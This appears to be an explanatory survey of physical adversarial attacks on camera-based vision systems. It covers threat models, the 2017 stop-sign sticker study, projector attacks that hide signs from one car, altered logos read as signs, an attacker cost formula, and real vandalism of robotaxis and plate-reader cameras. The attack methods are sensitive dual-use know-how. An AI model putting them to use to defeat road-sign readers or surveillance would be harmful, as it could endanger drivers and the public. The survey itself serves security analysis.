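# Physical adversarial examples: when an attacker needs one, and which changes to a scene count

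## What a physical adversarial example is and what a threat model must state

A physical adversarial example is an object, marking or light that an attacker designs to make a vision system make a mistake. The system may be the sign reader in a car, the person detector behind a surveillance camera or the face matcher at a locked door. In each case, a camera supplies an image, and a model trained on labelled images turns it into an output, such as the name of a sign or a box around a person. The attacker changes something in front of the camera without altering the model or the image file.

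Research on physical adversarial examples grew out of work on digital images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, traces the modern form of that work to 2013, when two groups independently showed how to use a model's internals to compute a change to an input that alters the model's output. For photographs, the change could be too small for a person to notice. Physical versions followed within a few years. Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, and Kurakin and colleagues found that a printed adversarial image could still fool a classifier through a smartphone camera.

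Suppose a car uses a camera and a model to recognize stop signs, and an attacker wants it to drive past one. The attacker could knock the sign down or put a bag over it, leaving no readable stop sign for a model or a human driver. Both are simple interference, which means covering, removing, damaging or replacing an object, or blinding a camera, without using knowledge about the model. The attacker could instead put stickers on the sign in a pattern computed to make the model output "Speed Limit 45" while a human driver still sees a somewhat defaced stop sign. When the stickers work, they do so because of how a particular model processes images. Knocking the sign down takes far less effort, as *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out, so an attacker would need a reason to use stickers instead.

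### Two definitions

Whether all three events produce an adversarial example depends on the definition. Gilmer and colleagues adopt a broad one from earlier work by Goodfellow and others, in which any input counts as an adversarial example if an attacker deliberately made it so that the model would get it wrong. This definition doesn't limit the size of a change or require an original input to change. It covers a picture that a spammer composes from scratch to get past a filter. Read literally, it also covers the bagged stop sign, if "no stop sign" is a mistake when there is a stop sign under the bag.

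The narrow definition covers only restricted, usually small changes to an input that the model had handled correctly. Gilmer and colleagues found it stated or implied in much of the literature. It excludes the bag and the spammer's picture, and it may or may not cover large stickers. NIST's glossary definition falls between the narrow and broad ones. It covers any modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, so there must be an original, but it doesn't limit how much the original can be changed. In their main text, Vassilev and colleagues add that adversarial examples resemble the original, for instance by some measure of distance.

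Researchers usually turn the narrow definition into an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. The list $\delta$ gives the change to each pixel value, so $x+\delta$ is the altered image. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the whole change, and $\varepsilon$, the norm bound, is the largest size allowed. The attacker is looking for the image within $\varepsilon$ of the original on which the model does worst.

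Researchers use several norms to measure the size of a change to an image. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and $\ell_0$ (strictly a count, though the literature treats it as a norm) is the number of values that change. The choice of norm matters a lot for stickers because they drastically change a limited patch of the image, which can be a small change in $\ell_0$ but a very large one in $\ell_\infty$.

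The problem holds the correct answer $y$ fixed, on the assumption that no change within the bound alters it. This is plausible for tiny changes but much less so for large ones. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that use roughly this setup, and they doubt that the norm tracks what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change in any of these norms.

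In a physical attack, the attacker changes a surface, and distance, light and the camera determine how that change affects the pixels. A bound on $\delta$ therefore limits a quantity that the attacker controls only indirectly. The sensor may be unable to register a very small $\delta$.

### Kinds of model, error and knowledge

A classifier takes an image, often already cropped to a single object, and returns one label from a fixed list. A detector takes a whole scene and must find the objects as well as name them, so it returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a score. Detectors are generally harder to attack because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, the attacker has to defeat the classification in many candidate boxes at different scales. Detectors can also make errors that a classifier given a cropped sign cannot. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is present,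 and an appearing attack makes it report one that is absent.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong output will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular wrong output, $y^*$. If the attacker wants a stop sign labeled "Speed Limit 45", the label "Yield" is a failure, though it would be enough for an untargeted attack. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain (2025)*, a study of attacks on road signs, treats targeted attacks as more powerful. It argues that hiding and untargeted attacks mostly disrupt service, while a targeted error could make a car speed up at a stop sign, but that argument holds only if the car acts on the label.

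Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its parameters, and can calculate how each pixel affects the loss and adjust the pattern accordingly. Few real attackers know that much, and researchers study this case mainly to test a system against the worst-case adversary. A black-box attacker may be able to submit inputs and see outputs, or may have no contact with the model at all. Such an attacker can still attempt a transfer attack, which means building the pattern on a model they know fully and using it against the target. These patterns sometimes work on the target, though how often a given pattern does so has to be measured. One proposed explanation for transfer is that different models learn overlapping boundaries between classes.

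### One pattern, many views

In the digital problem there is one image $x$. A sign by the road gives a moving camera a whole series of images, from far and near, head-on and oblique, in sun and shade, while the stickers on it stay the same. A pattern tuned to one photograph has no particular reason to work in the next. The usual remedy is to average the loss over many sampled views:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\; J\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y^{*}\big)$$

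$T$ is a distribution over transformations such as rotation, scaling and changes of brightness, and $t$ is one draw from it. $f$ is the model, and $J$ measures how far its output is from the attacker's chosen label $y^*$, so the attacker now minimises. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over draws. This method is called expectation over transformation. It produces a pattern that may not be the best for any single view but is good enough for many.

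In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of this step on adversarial patches, which are patterns that cover part of an object. They placed the patches in three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes so that they could move a virtual camera around. Patches made without averaging had almost no effect away from the view they were designed for. Most of the improvement came from averaging over geometric changes (rotation, perspective, scale), while averaging over blur, noise and compression alone brought almost none.

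They also printed patches and attached them to seven real objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. The patches produced the attacker's label in 45.26% of all matched photographs. Within one metre, the rate was 62.57% nearly head-on and 0.19% at angles beyond 45 degrees. At the same steep angles but between one and three metres away, it was 66.89%, so the rate does not fall off smoothly. With only seven objects, some of this variation may reflect which objects were photographed in each range.

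Yuan and Zhang then compared the prints with a simulated test that warps the flat pattern to fit the view and pastes it into the picture. For the close, steep views, the simulation predicted a success rate of 59.85%, but the real prints almost never worked. An attack tested only by simulated warping of a flat image has therefore not been shown to work under physical conditions.

### The road-sign study of 2017

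In the standard historical example, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues computed black and white stickers intended to make a classifier label a real, full-sized American stop sign "Speed Limit 45". They averaged the loss over sampled views, as above, but took some of those views from photographs of actual signs at different distances and angles, because they suspected that purely synthetic transformations would miss some physical effects.

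Two additions dealt with physical constraints. The first was a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that confines the pattern to chosen regions of the sign, since an attacker cannot repaint the background. The team shaped the masks to resemble graffiti or abstract art, reasoning that people expect vandalism and ignore it. The second was a printability term. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances between that colour and every colour the printer can produce, then adds up the results. A colour that the printer can match exactly contributes zero, so the term favours colours that the printer can reproduce accurately.

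The main target was LISA-CNN, a small network that the team had trained on the 17 most common sign types in a US dataset. It labelled 91% of its test images correctly. The lab test used fifteen combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and up to 60 degrees off-centre. A misreading counted only if the network had labelled the clean sign correctly from the same position, which rules out errors that would have happened anyway. The abstract-art stickers produced "Speed Limit 45" in all fifteen positions, which is the source of the often-repeated 100% figure. A second design, graffiti lettering, did so in ten of the fifteen (66.67%), and all five misses were at ten feet or closer.

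For the drive-by test, the team mounted a smartphone on a car, began recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove toward it at no more than 20 miles an hour. They then ran the network on every tenth frame. When the sign carried the abstract-art stickers, the network classified 84.8% of those frames as "Speed Limit 45", while it labelled a clean sign correctly in every frame.

The comparison with clean signs is careful, and testing outside the lab was a real advance on most earlier work. But some of the margins in the lab tests were small. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the network gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The attack was also white-box, and the team cropped each image by hand, so the network always received a neatly framed sign. When they later cropped more loosely and at random, the abstract-art stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time and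 any wrong label about 90% of the time.

Most importantly, the target was a classifier of that period, which the researchers had built themselves. They excluded detectors from the study and did not test a commercial car. Attention has since shifted toward detectors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tabulates fourteen physical attacks on visual perception, of which nine target detectors and three target classifiers. The results do support Eykholt and colleagues' own conclusion that defenders should not count on distance, angle and other physical noise to protect them.

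### The fields of a threat model

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and limits, and who or what might stop the attack. Without one, a figure like 84.8% has no definite meaning. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) say the same about attack success rates in general and warn against comparing rates across different threat models. Most of the fields in the table below follow Gilmer and colleagues, and the last column fills them in for the road-sign stickers.

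| Field | What to state | The road-sign stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which error the attacker needs, and what for | Targeted: "Speed Limit 45" in place of "Stop" |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model | Everything (white-box) |
| Action space | All the changes open to the attacker | Printable stickers inside a mask on the sign's face |
| Starting point | The unaltered object or scene, and whether the attacker chose it | An existing full-sized stop sign |
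| Physical access | What the attacker can reach, and for how long | The sign, but not the car's systems |
| Observers | Who may see the altered scene and act on it | People who take the stickers for graffiti (an assumption) |
| Order of moves | Who commits first, and who can still adapt | The model is fixed; the attacker then designs against it |
| System's response | What the whole product does with the error | Outside the test, which ended at the label |

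An attacker's physical access and knowledge of the model vary independently. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models (2026)*, which studies models that take in both images and text, the attacker can place a poster or an everyday object in the system's surroundings but knows little more than the system's name and cannot query it. The attacker in the road-sign study knows the model completely and can reach one sign. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters (2025)*, the attacker wears a patch designed with full knowledge of one person detector and then has to get past detectors that he or she has never examined. A report should give the success rates for both the studied detector and the others, because success against the first does not establish success against the rest.

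The starting point determines how much freedom the attacker has before changing anything. An attacker who wants to cause a crash at any junction can look for the stop sign that is already hardest to read, while one targeting a particular junction has to work with the sign there. Gilmer and colleagues combine the starting point with the permitted changes to define five broad action spaces, ranging from undetectable changes to no restrictions.

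A result can reverse depending on whether the attacker or the defender commits first. An attacker who commits first gives the defender a large advantage, because the defender can collect examples of the pattern and train a new model on them. If the defender commits first, the attacker can design against a fixed model. In physical attacks, the attacker usually designs second, but a printed patch cannot change once it is up, and Yuan and Zhang include this limit in their threat model. A defender who can update the model while the patch is still on the wall can therefore respond to it.

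Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify only some of its frames and take a majority vote before acting. An attack that succeeded in 84.8% of frames would then easily win a vote taken over the whole approach. But that rate does not show when the correct readings occur, and several in a row just before the junction might still stop the car. Surveillance raises a similar problem, because a person whom the detector misses in one frame may be detected in the next, or by an infrared camera. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems (2026)* therefore analyses the whole pipeline, and asks that studies of attacks report how long the effect lasts and whether it holds across different sensors.

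## When covering, removing or blinding is enough

An attacker who can put stickers on a stop sign can also cover it with a bag. Gilmer and colleagues used this observation to build a test for research that claims a security motive. The test asks how likely an attacker with the stated goal would be to choose a designed pattern over a method that involves no machine learning. They applied it to scenarios that papers on defences had used as motivation. Those papers seldom discussed their scenarios in detail, and Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work under the usual norm-bound rules that had tried to secure a real system.

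An attacker who wants an outcome such as a crash does not care whether a model's error causes it. If an easier method causes it at least as often, a sensible attacker uses that method, and a defence that stops only designed patterns does not reduce the danger. Gilmer and colleagues therefore take an easier attack that needs no labelling error as a sign that research on such errors may miss something important about the system's security. The conclusion about defences holds only while the easier method remains available. If a city inspected its signs every hour, inspectors would soon remove a bag covering one, and a pattern they overlooked might become the best method left.

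### Stop signs, licence plates and cheques

In the stop-sign scenario, the attacker wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. This doesn't require a subtle change, so the attacker can put a bag over the sign, knock it down or cover it with a picture of another sign. Gilmer and colleagues weigh the effort of each option against its effect. A subtle pattern takes expertise to make, may not transfer to the system in the car, and has to work despite changes in light, viewing angle and image size. Knocking the sign down avoids these problems. They put its success in "tricking" the model at 100%, but they don't estimate how often a car would then crash.

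An attacker can make a model read "Speed Limit 45" at a stop sign by taping a printed speed-limit sign over it, provided that the model reads speed-limit signs correctly. This weakens one argument for designed patterns like the road-sign stickers of 2017, which is that they can produce a wrong reading of the attacker's choice, while a bag over the sign cannot. The printed sign also hides the stop sign from human drivers, but that doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants a crash.

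Problems with signs also arise without an attacker. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Detectors also miss some ordinary signs. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the designers of self-driving cars already have to build control systems that stay safe when sign detection fails. Even a perfect detector would not remove this need, they argue, because it cannot detect a missing sign. They doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny adversarial changes but makes more mistakes on unaltered signs.

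Deployed cars have not fully met this requirement. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis could not get through junctions where the traffic signals had gone out, and they caused gridlock, according to SFist's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026). The cars failed by stopping, so the incident suggests that an attacker could cause a traffic jam by disabling signals, but not that they could cause a crash.

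Researchers have suggested that a driver could use an adversarial licence plate to avoid traffic-camera fines. The driver would have some reason to keep the plate looking normal, in case the police stopped the car for something else. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone who wrongly receives a ticket can challenge it in court. Gilmer and colleagues therefore expect a misread plate only to lead to a human review, in which someone reads the correct number from the photograph. A clear spray intended to overexpose the plate, a retractable cover or some fake mud would hide the number from the reviewer as well.

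This reasoning is weaker for the networks of plate readers that American police now use. KMUW's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) explains that these cameras capture billions of plates a month and that police can search the records later to see where a car has been. Nobody can check billions of readings by eye, so a misread plate could sit in the records under the wrong number without anyone looking at it. KMUW also cites a California police department that found misread plates in 71% of the alerts it received from one company's cameras. That isn't the error rate for all plates, because an ordinary plate sets off an alert only if it is misread as a wanted car's. Still, a driver who wants to stay out of the records has less to fear from human review than one who wants to avoid a fine, though covering the plate with mud works for both.

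In the cheque scenario, an attacker designs a cheque that a bank's model reads as a larger amount than the one written on it. People already commit cheque fraud without fooling any model. Gilmer and colleagues add that the cash machine keeps an image of the cheque, and a teller who compares it with the transaction will see that they don't match, so the bank will reverse the payment sooner. A traditional forgery shows the same false amount to the machine and the teller, so here, as with the plate, only the designed attack leaves an image that contradicts the machine's reading.

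### A formula for comparing the options

The same few quantities recur in these cases, and a simple formula can rank an attacker's options:

$$W = (1-d)\,p\,V - c - dL$$

$W$ is the average value of an option to the attacker. $V$ is the value of the desired effect, and $p$ is the chance of that effect if the attack stays in place. The chance that someone discovers and removes the attack before it works is $d$. The cost of preparing and placing the attack, including the attacker's time, is $c$, and $L$ is the loss on discovery, such as a fine or a prison sentence. The attack succeeds if it escapes discovery, with probability $1-d$, and then works, with probability $p$. The attacker bears $c$ in every case but $L$ only if the attack is discovered. Doing nothing is worth zero. An attacker who expects punishment even after succeeding can subtract it from $V$.

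The effect in $p$ is the final outcome, such as a car driving through the junction, so a success rate for labels cannot be used as $p$.

Suppose an attacker wants a driverless car to run one particular stop sign. The numbers in this example are invented, and money is in arbitrary units.

| Option | $p$ | $d$ | $V$ | $c$ | $L$ | Worth to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag over the sign | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,800 − 10 − 400 = 1,390 |
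| Designed stickers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 − 2,000 − 100 = −300 |

Passers-by are more likely to report the bag than the stickers, but the bag is more likely to work while it is up. With these numbers the two differences cancel out, and either method succeeds 18% of the time. The bag is the better choice because it costs almost nothing. The stickers' lower risk of discovery saves the attacker 300 on average, but they cost 1,990 more than the bag.

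More generally, with $a$ for the designed pattern and $b$ for the bag, the pattern is the better choice when

$$\big[(1-d_a)p_a-(1-d_b)p_b\big]V + (d_b-d_a)L > c_a-c_b$$

The left side is the attacker's total gain from any higher chance of success and any lower chance of discovery, and the right side is the extra cost. The next table changes one variable at a time in the invented example and gives the value at which the stickers become a better choice than the bag.

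| Change | Stickers overtake the bag | Are they then worth making? |
|---|---|---|
| The stickers get cheaper | Below 310 | Yes |
| The stickers are more likely to work | Above 0.39 | Yes |
| People are more likely to discover the bag | Above 0.82 | No, both options lose money |
| Discovery costs the attacker more, with either method | Above about 6,630 | No, both options lose money |
| The effect is worth more to the attacker | Never | The bag stays ahead |

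In this example, watching signs more closely or punishing interference more harshly mostly makes attackers give up rather than switch to designed patterns, because the stickers were not worth making in the first place. The last row depends on the two methods being equally likely to succeed. If a bag could not achieve the goal at all, $p$ for the bag would be zero, and the stickers would be worth making once $V$ passed about 11,700.

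### Interference with robotaxis and cameras

People have interfered with deployed vision systems many times, mostly by very cheap methods. In July 2023, an activist group called Safe Street Rebel set out to stop the driverless taxis that Waymo and Cruise were running in San Francisco. In a video, the group told viewers to find a traffic cone, make sure the car was empty and put the cone gently on its hood, as Taylor reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (2023). The car then stayed in place with its lights flashing until someone removed the cone. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* attributes dozens of these incidents to the group over a few months.

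Neither company told reporters why a cone had this effect. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student who studied similar behaviour in open-source data, told KQED that developers make such cars very conservative because a safety violation would be so serious. If that is the reason, the protesters did not need the car to mislabel anything. Staying put is a sensible response to an object correctly detected on the hood, so the cone is the kind of easier route that Gilmer and colleagues had in mind.

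The effect was limited too, because a cone stops one car until somebody removes it, and at the time Waymo had about 100 cars on the road and Cruise had up to 300 at night. A Cruise spokesperson told Taylor that the protests had little impact on its fleet. But the group also wanted publicity, and it got national coverage using borrowed cones.

Since then, people have found they don't need the cone. Waymo's cars will not move if someone stands too close. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who kept a car from moving this way for six minutes in January 2026, punching its windows while three passengers sat inside. The car drove off when he stepped far enough away.

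These people face very different consequences if they are caught. In 2024, Waymo sued a San Francisco resident over slashed tyres on 19 cars, claiming nearly $22,000 in damage, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024). The following year, prosecutors in the city charged a man with several counts of vandalism. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* reports allegations that he dived onto a car's hood and put a cone on its sensors.

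A man in Denver has so far faced no penalty for boxing in Waymo cars with traffic cones and throwing eggs at them. Waymo linked him to about 30 incidents after it began service there in September 2026. Police had photographs and video of him, as Stumpf notes in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, and cleaning the cars cost the company about $2,000. According to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, the district attorney's office saw no crime because the eggs had done no damage. The office has since begun to collect evidence of possible damage, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, so his $L$ may still rise. Until it does, the cameras on the cars do little to deter him.

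Opponents of police plate readers target the camera itself. KMUW reports on a man in Crystal, Minnesota, who stands at a junction a few times a week and holds a yellow sign on a long pole in front of a camera made by Flock Safety, the main focus of these protests. Others have painted over lenses and cut down poles. The Source's *Young People Are Destroying 'Flock Safety Cameras' In Viral Trend* (2026) describes a Virginia man who faces 19 felony and six misdemeanour charges over 13 destroyed cameras. The man in Crystal blocks the camera only while he stands there. Destroying a camera stops it from recording until someone replaces it, but carries a much larger $L$.

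Nobody in these reports used a designed pattern, which is what Gilmer and colleagues would predict. But a cone or a pot of paint suited these people's goals, and several of them wanted an audience. A Safe Street Rebel organiser told KQED that a coned car was "a funny image that could captivate people". For such a protester, being seen is part of $V$. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about attackers who have to stay hidden.

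### What attackers do when the target is software

Attackers who have to stay hidden are common in computer security, and they too seem to prefer simple methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that anyone outside research had used the mathematics of adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and failures involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from gradients, which a white-box attacker calculates to find how each part of an input affects the loss.

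Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for data from its working detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords and other details. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The great majority of those that turned out to be phishing looked different from anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

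The sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would not include a skilled attack that the detector passed with confidence. Guesswork is also more useful in phishing than in altering road signs. A phisher can easily put up many pages and see which ones survive, while someone who alters road signs has to visit each one and risks being discovered every time.

The same work also describes a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they did not know, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team needed 608 but was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure $c$ by the number of queries, but an attacker with limited time might well have preferred the third-place team's method.

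Few researchers measure cost in any other way. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, which covered only expenses, and none measured the human effort involved. In the invented stop-sign example, $c$ determined the ranking, and it is the quantity researchers know least about for real attacks.

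*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with systems that detect intruders in computer networks, repeats the claim about gradients, relying on the earlier work rather than a new search for cases. Its argument about access is more useful here. An outsider attacking such a system does not have the model's gradients and usually cannot query it, so the practical options are simple changes made without feedback from the model.

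However, an attacker can design something without computing a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker might use fuzzing, trying many variations and keeping whichever works best. Gilmer and colleagues describe how users of a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog fooled it with everyday objects and with a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, apparently without any expertise in machine learning. They fall between the vandal with a bag and the researcher with a white-box attack. They need patience and access to the system or a copy of it, which may cost much less than the 2,000 in the example.

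### If designing a pattern becomes cheap

Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The absence of recorded attacks is weaker evidence because some successful attacks are hard to recognise. A cone on a hood is obvious in a photograph, but stickers can pass for graffiti, and after a crash investigators might attribute the misreading to an ordinary error. The records also reflect what attacks cost and which systems were in use at the time.

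A finding that nobody has demonstrated an attack can quickly go out of date. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from the road-sign study. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that could fool a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune. Other researchers have since published several such attacks.

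Lu and colleagues also described what would make such a pattern dangerous. They imagined a template that anyone with a can of spray paint could use to make a detector read a stop sign as a yield sign. A template changes $c$, because one person does the design work and everyone else pays only for paint and a trip to the sign. Suppose that 1,950 of the 2,000 in the invented example goes on design and 50 on materials and placement. An attacker who uses the same design on $n$ signs then pays

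$$c = \frac{1950}{n} + 50$$

for each. At eight signs the cost falls below the 310 at which the stickers overtake the bag. Someone who downloads the template for nothing pays 50, and the stickers are then worth 1,650 against 1,390 for the bag.

These figures assume that the pattern keeps working, but different cars run different models, and their makers can also download the template and train against it. Retraining would only have to lower the stickers' chance of success from 0.2 to just under 0.17 for the bag to be the better choice again.

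## Goals that simple interference cannot achieve

The effort of designing a pattern matters only when putting a bag over the sign would achieve the same goal, and for some goals it would not. A cover hides an object from everyone for as long as it stays in place, and the attacker cannot choose what the system reports instead. An attacker who wants to affect only certain observers or moments, or to cause a particular output, needs another method, though not necessarily a designed pattern.

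### When covering and removing fail

Five features of a goal can rule out simple interference or make it less attractive. A goal requires a designed pattern if an attacker can achieve it only by exploiting the model's errors, and favours one if other methods would work but cost more or carry more risk.

The attacker may need a specific false output, such as "Stop" on an open road. Covering things can't produce that. A designed pattern suits this goal but isn't required, because a counterfeit sign can also work. A designed pattern is also useful but not required when the attack should affect only some viewers or machines. A bag left on a sign affects everyone, but an attacker can limit who is affected by choosing when the attack happens or the angle from which it works, without knowing anything about the model.

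An attacker comes closest to needing an adversarial example when the object must stay usable for people. Suppose a driver and a camera see the same sign from nearly the same place and in the same light, and the driver must still read it correctly. The attack then works only if the model misreads a view that a person reads correctly. The attacker may not have to design such a view. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model gets an ordinary input wrong. That may be enough for an attacker who can choose the junction, but one who needs a dependable error at a particular junction will probably have to design an input.

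Some systems treat a blocked view as a fault and stop safely, so covering the camera does not help an attacker who wants the system to keep running and act on an error. The adversarial umbrella FlyTrap, for instance, works only while the target drone keeps tracking. Such an attacker needs an input that the system accepts as valid. A photograph or a counterfeit sign may also meet that requirement, so this goal favours a designed pattern but does not require one.

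The attack may also have to last without repair. Gilmer and colleagues note that a less noticeable attack may give the attacker better deniability and more time before detection, but they treat this as a benefit, not a hard constraint. An attacker can replace a bag whenever someone removes it, but risks discovery on each visit.

These features matter more in combination, because each one rules out different alternatives. A counterfeit sign can produce the output an attacker chose, but people see the same false message. An attacker can target one car by briefly covering a sign, but can't use the cover to produce a chosen output.

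### Hiding a stop sign from one car

Stickers on a stop sign affect every car whose system they fool. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *SLAP*, consider an attacker who may want only certain cars to miss the sign. They reject stickers for this purpose because stickers would hide the sign continuously, which they call equivalent to covering or removing it. Passengers would also become suspicious when they realised that an altered sign was the reason cars were not stopping. Their attacker instead points a projector at the sign and switches it on when the chosen car approaches. The attacker needs a line of sight to the sign but no physical access, and the light leaves no mark.

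A projector can't make a sign any colour the attacker wants, because its light mixes with daylight and with the sign's own red and white. The team therefore projected 27 plain colours onto the sign, recorded the results with a camera and trained a small network to predict how any projected colour would appear on the sign. They then computed the image to project by calculating gradients through this network and the target model, averaging over sampled backgrounds, sizes and angles.

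The indoor tests used a real stop sign and a mid-range office projector, costing roughly $1,500, placed two metres from it. In dim light (120 lux), the detector YOLOv3 missed the sign in every frame and another detector, Mask R-CNN, missed it in 97.1% of frames. Both missed it less often in brighter light: Mask R-CNN in 14.0% of frames at 300 lux, and YOLOv3 in 17.8% at 600 lux. Outdoors, a clear day provides roughly 400 lux at sunrise or sunset, and a sunny day can provide about 18,000.

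The team also drove a car towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h on a private road shortly before sunset, again in about 120 lux. When the car was 18 to 7 metres away, both detectors missed the sign in over 77% of frames. Two sign classifiers, including the LISA-CNN from the 2017 road-sign study, failed in every frame. These models are now several generations old, so the results are best read as showing that projected light can work as an attack at dusk.

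The main tests compare the projection with an unaltered sign, so they don't show whether a plain bright light on the sign would work as well. However, the team also tried each projection on models it was not made for. At 120 lux, the projections made for the two detectors never fooled one of the sign classifiers, so shining a strong pattern on the sign was not enough for that model. The detectors were more susceptible, missing the sign in 28% to 41% of frames under projections made for the classifiers. Arbitrary light would probably do worse than that, since designed patterns can transfer between models. A light aimed at the car's camera would be just as selective, but the car might treat a blinded camera as a fault and stop.

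Briefly covering the sign is a stronger alternative to using a projector. Someone standing beside the sign could hold a board in front of it as the chosen car arrives, then take the board away. Like a projection, the board leaves no mark, and it works at noon and against any model. The projector is better if the attacker can't reach the sign, or if a person in the car would take over on seeing a board but not on seeing an oddly coloured sign. Even then, the attacker must be close. Lovisotto and colleagues calculate that a $3,200 projector could work from 7.5 metres away and a $44,379 one from 13 metres. If the car keeps its camera recordings, they will show the board or the projection, whichever was used.

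### Making a car read a sign that isn't there

A projector can hide a sign from one car, but an attacker may want the car to report a sign where there is none. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) start with objects that are not traffic signs. They slightly alter familiar logos, or take blank discs and fill in a shape or a phrase such as "Hello, World!" with computed colours. People are meant to see an advertisement or graffiti, while the system reports a traffic sign of the attacker's choice.

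The target system detected circular shapes in each frame, cropped them and passed them to a classifier trained on 43 types of German traffic sign. It discarded any result with low confidence. Such a system rarely mistakes an ordinary logo for a sign, because the logo's label changes with the viewing angle and the confidence is usually low. In *Rogue Signs* (2018), a shorter account of the work, the classifier labelled one unaltered logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, and the system rejected it. The classifier labelled the altered logo "Stop" with a confidence of 1.0. A plain coloured disc could also get a confident label, but the label depended on brightness and orientation, so an attacker could not choose it.

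For the road test, the team picked two examples of each kind that had done well in simulation and printed them as 30-inch posters. They fixed the posters to a pole and drove towards them from about 25 metres away at 16 km/h. The custom discs produced the chosen label in 96.51% of the frames in which the system detected a sign, and the logos did so in 52.50%. These rates exclude frames without a detection, so they can be higher than the share of all frames in which the attack worked.

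The team also ran the videos through a second classifier not used to design the posters. The best disc scored 97.71% and the best logo 32.73%. But the posters were hand-picked, and both classifiers were trained on the same data. Among all the digital examples, only 3.33% of the discs and 14.28% of the logos fooled the second classifier. An attacker who can't test candidates against the target should expect results closer to the digital ones. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) reports that Morgulis and colleagues later extended the method and tested printed signs in a drive-by experiment without access to the target's internals.

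As with the speed-limit sign taped over a stop sign, a counterfeit stop sign achieves the same result as the altered advertisement with less work. The classifier correctly classified 98.5% of its test images of real signs, and a good copy should work on other cars' systems too. The advertisement has an advantage only when the attacker needs people not to notice a traffic sign. Human drivers would obey a counterfeit stop sign or report it, and a person supervising the car would know why it had braked. An advertisement that only a model classifies as a stop sign could stay up much longer.

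The attacker could also put an ordinary picture of a stop sign in an advertisement, such as one for a driving school. People would understand that it is a picture, but a model might well report a stop sign, as with the road-sign shirts that Gilmer and colleagues mention. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model to do this. A designed logo is better only if a picture of a sign would arouse suspicion, or if the system can reject pictures of signs but not the logo.

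Sitawarin and colleagues also built signs that show people and cameras different things without exploiting any error in the model. They printed two interlaced pictures and stuck them behind a sheet of small lenses, so the viewing angle determines which picture is visible. In an indoor test with three such signs, a phone camera 1.9 metres away captured one picture from a height of 1.5 metres and the other from 0.8 metres. The classifier classified each picture correctly.

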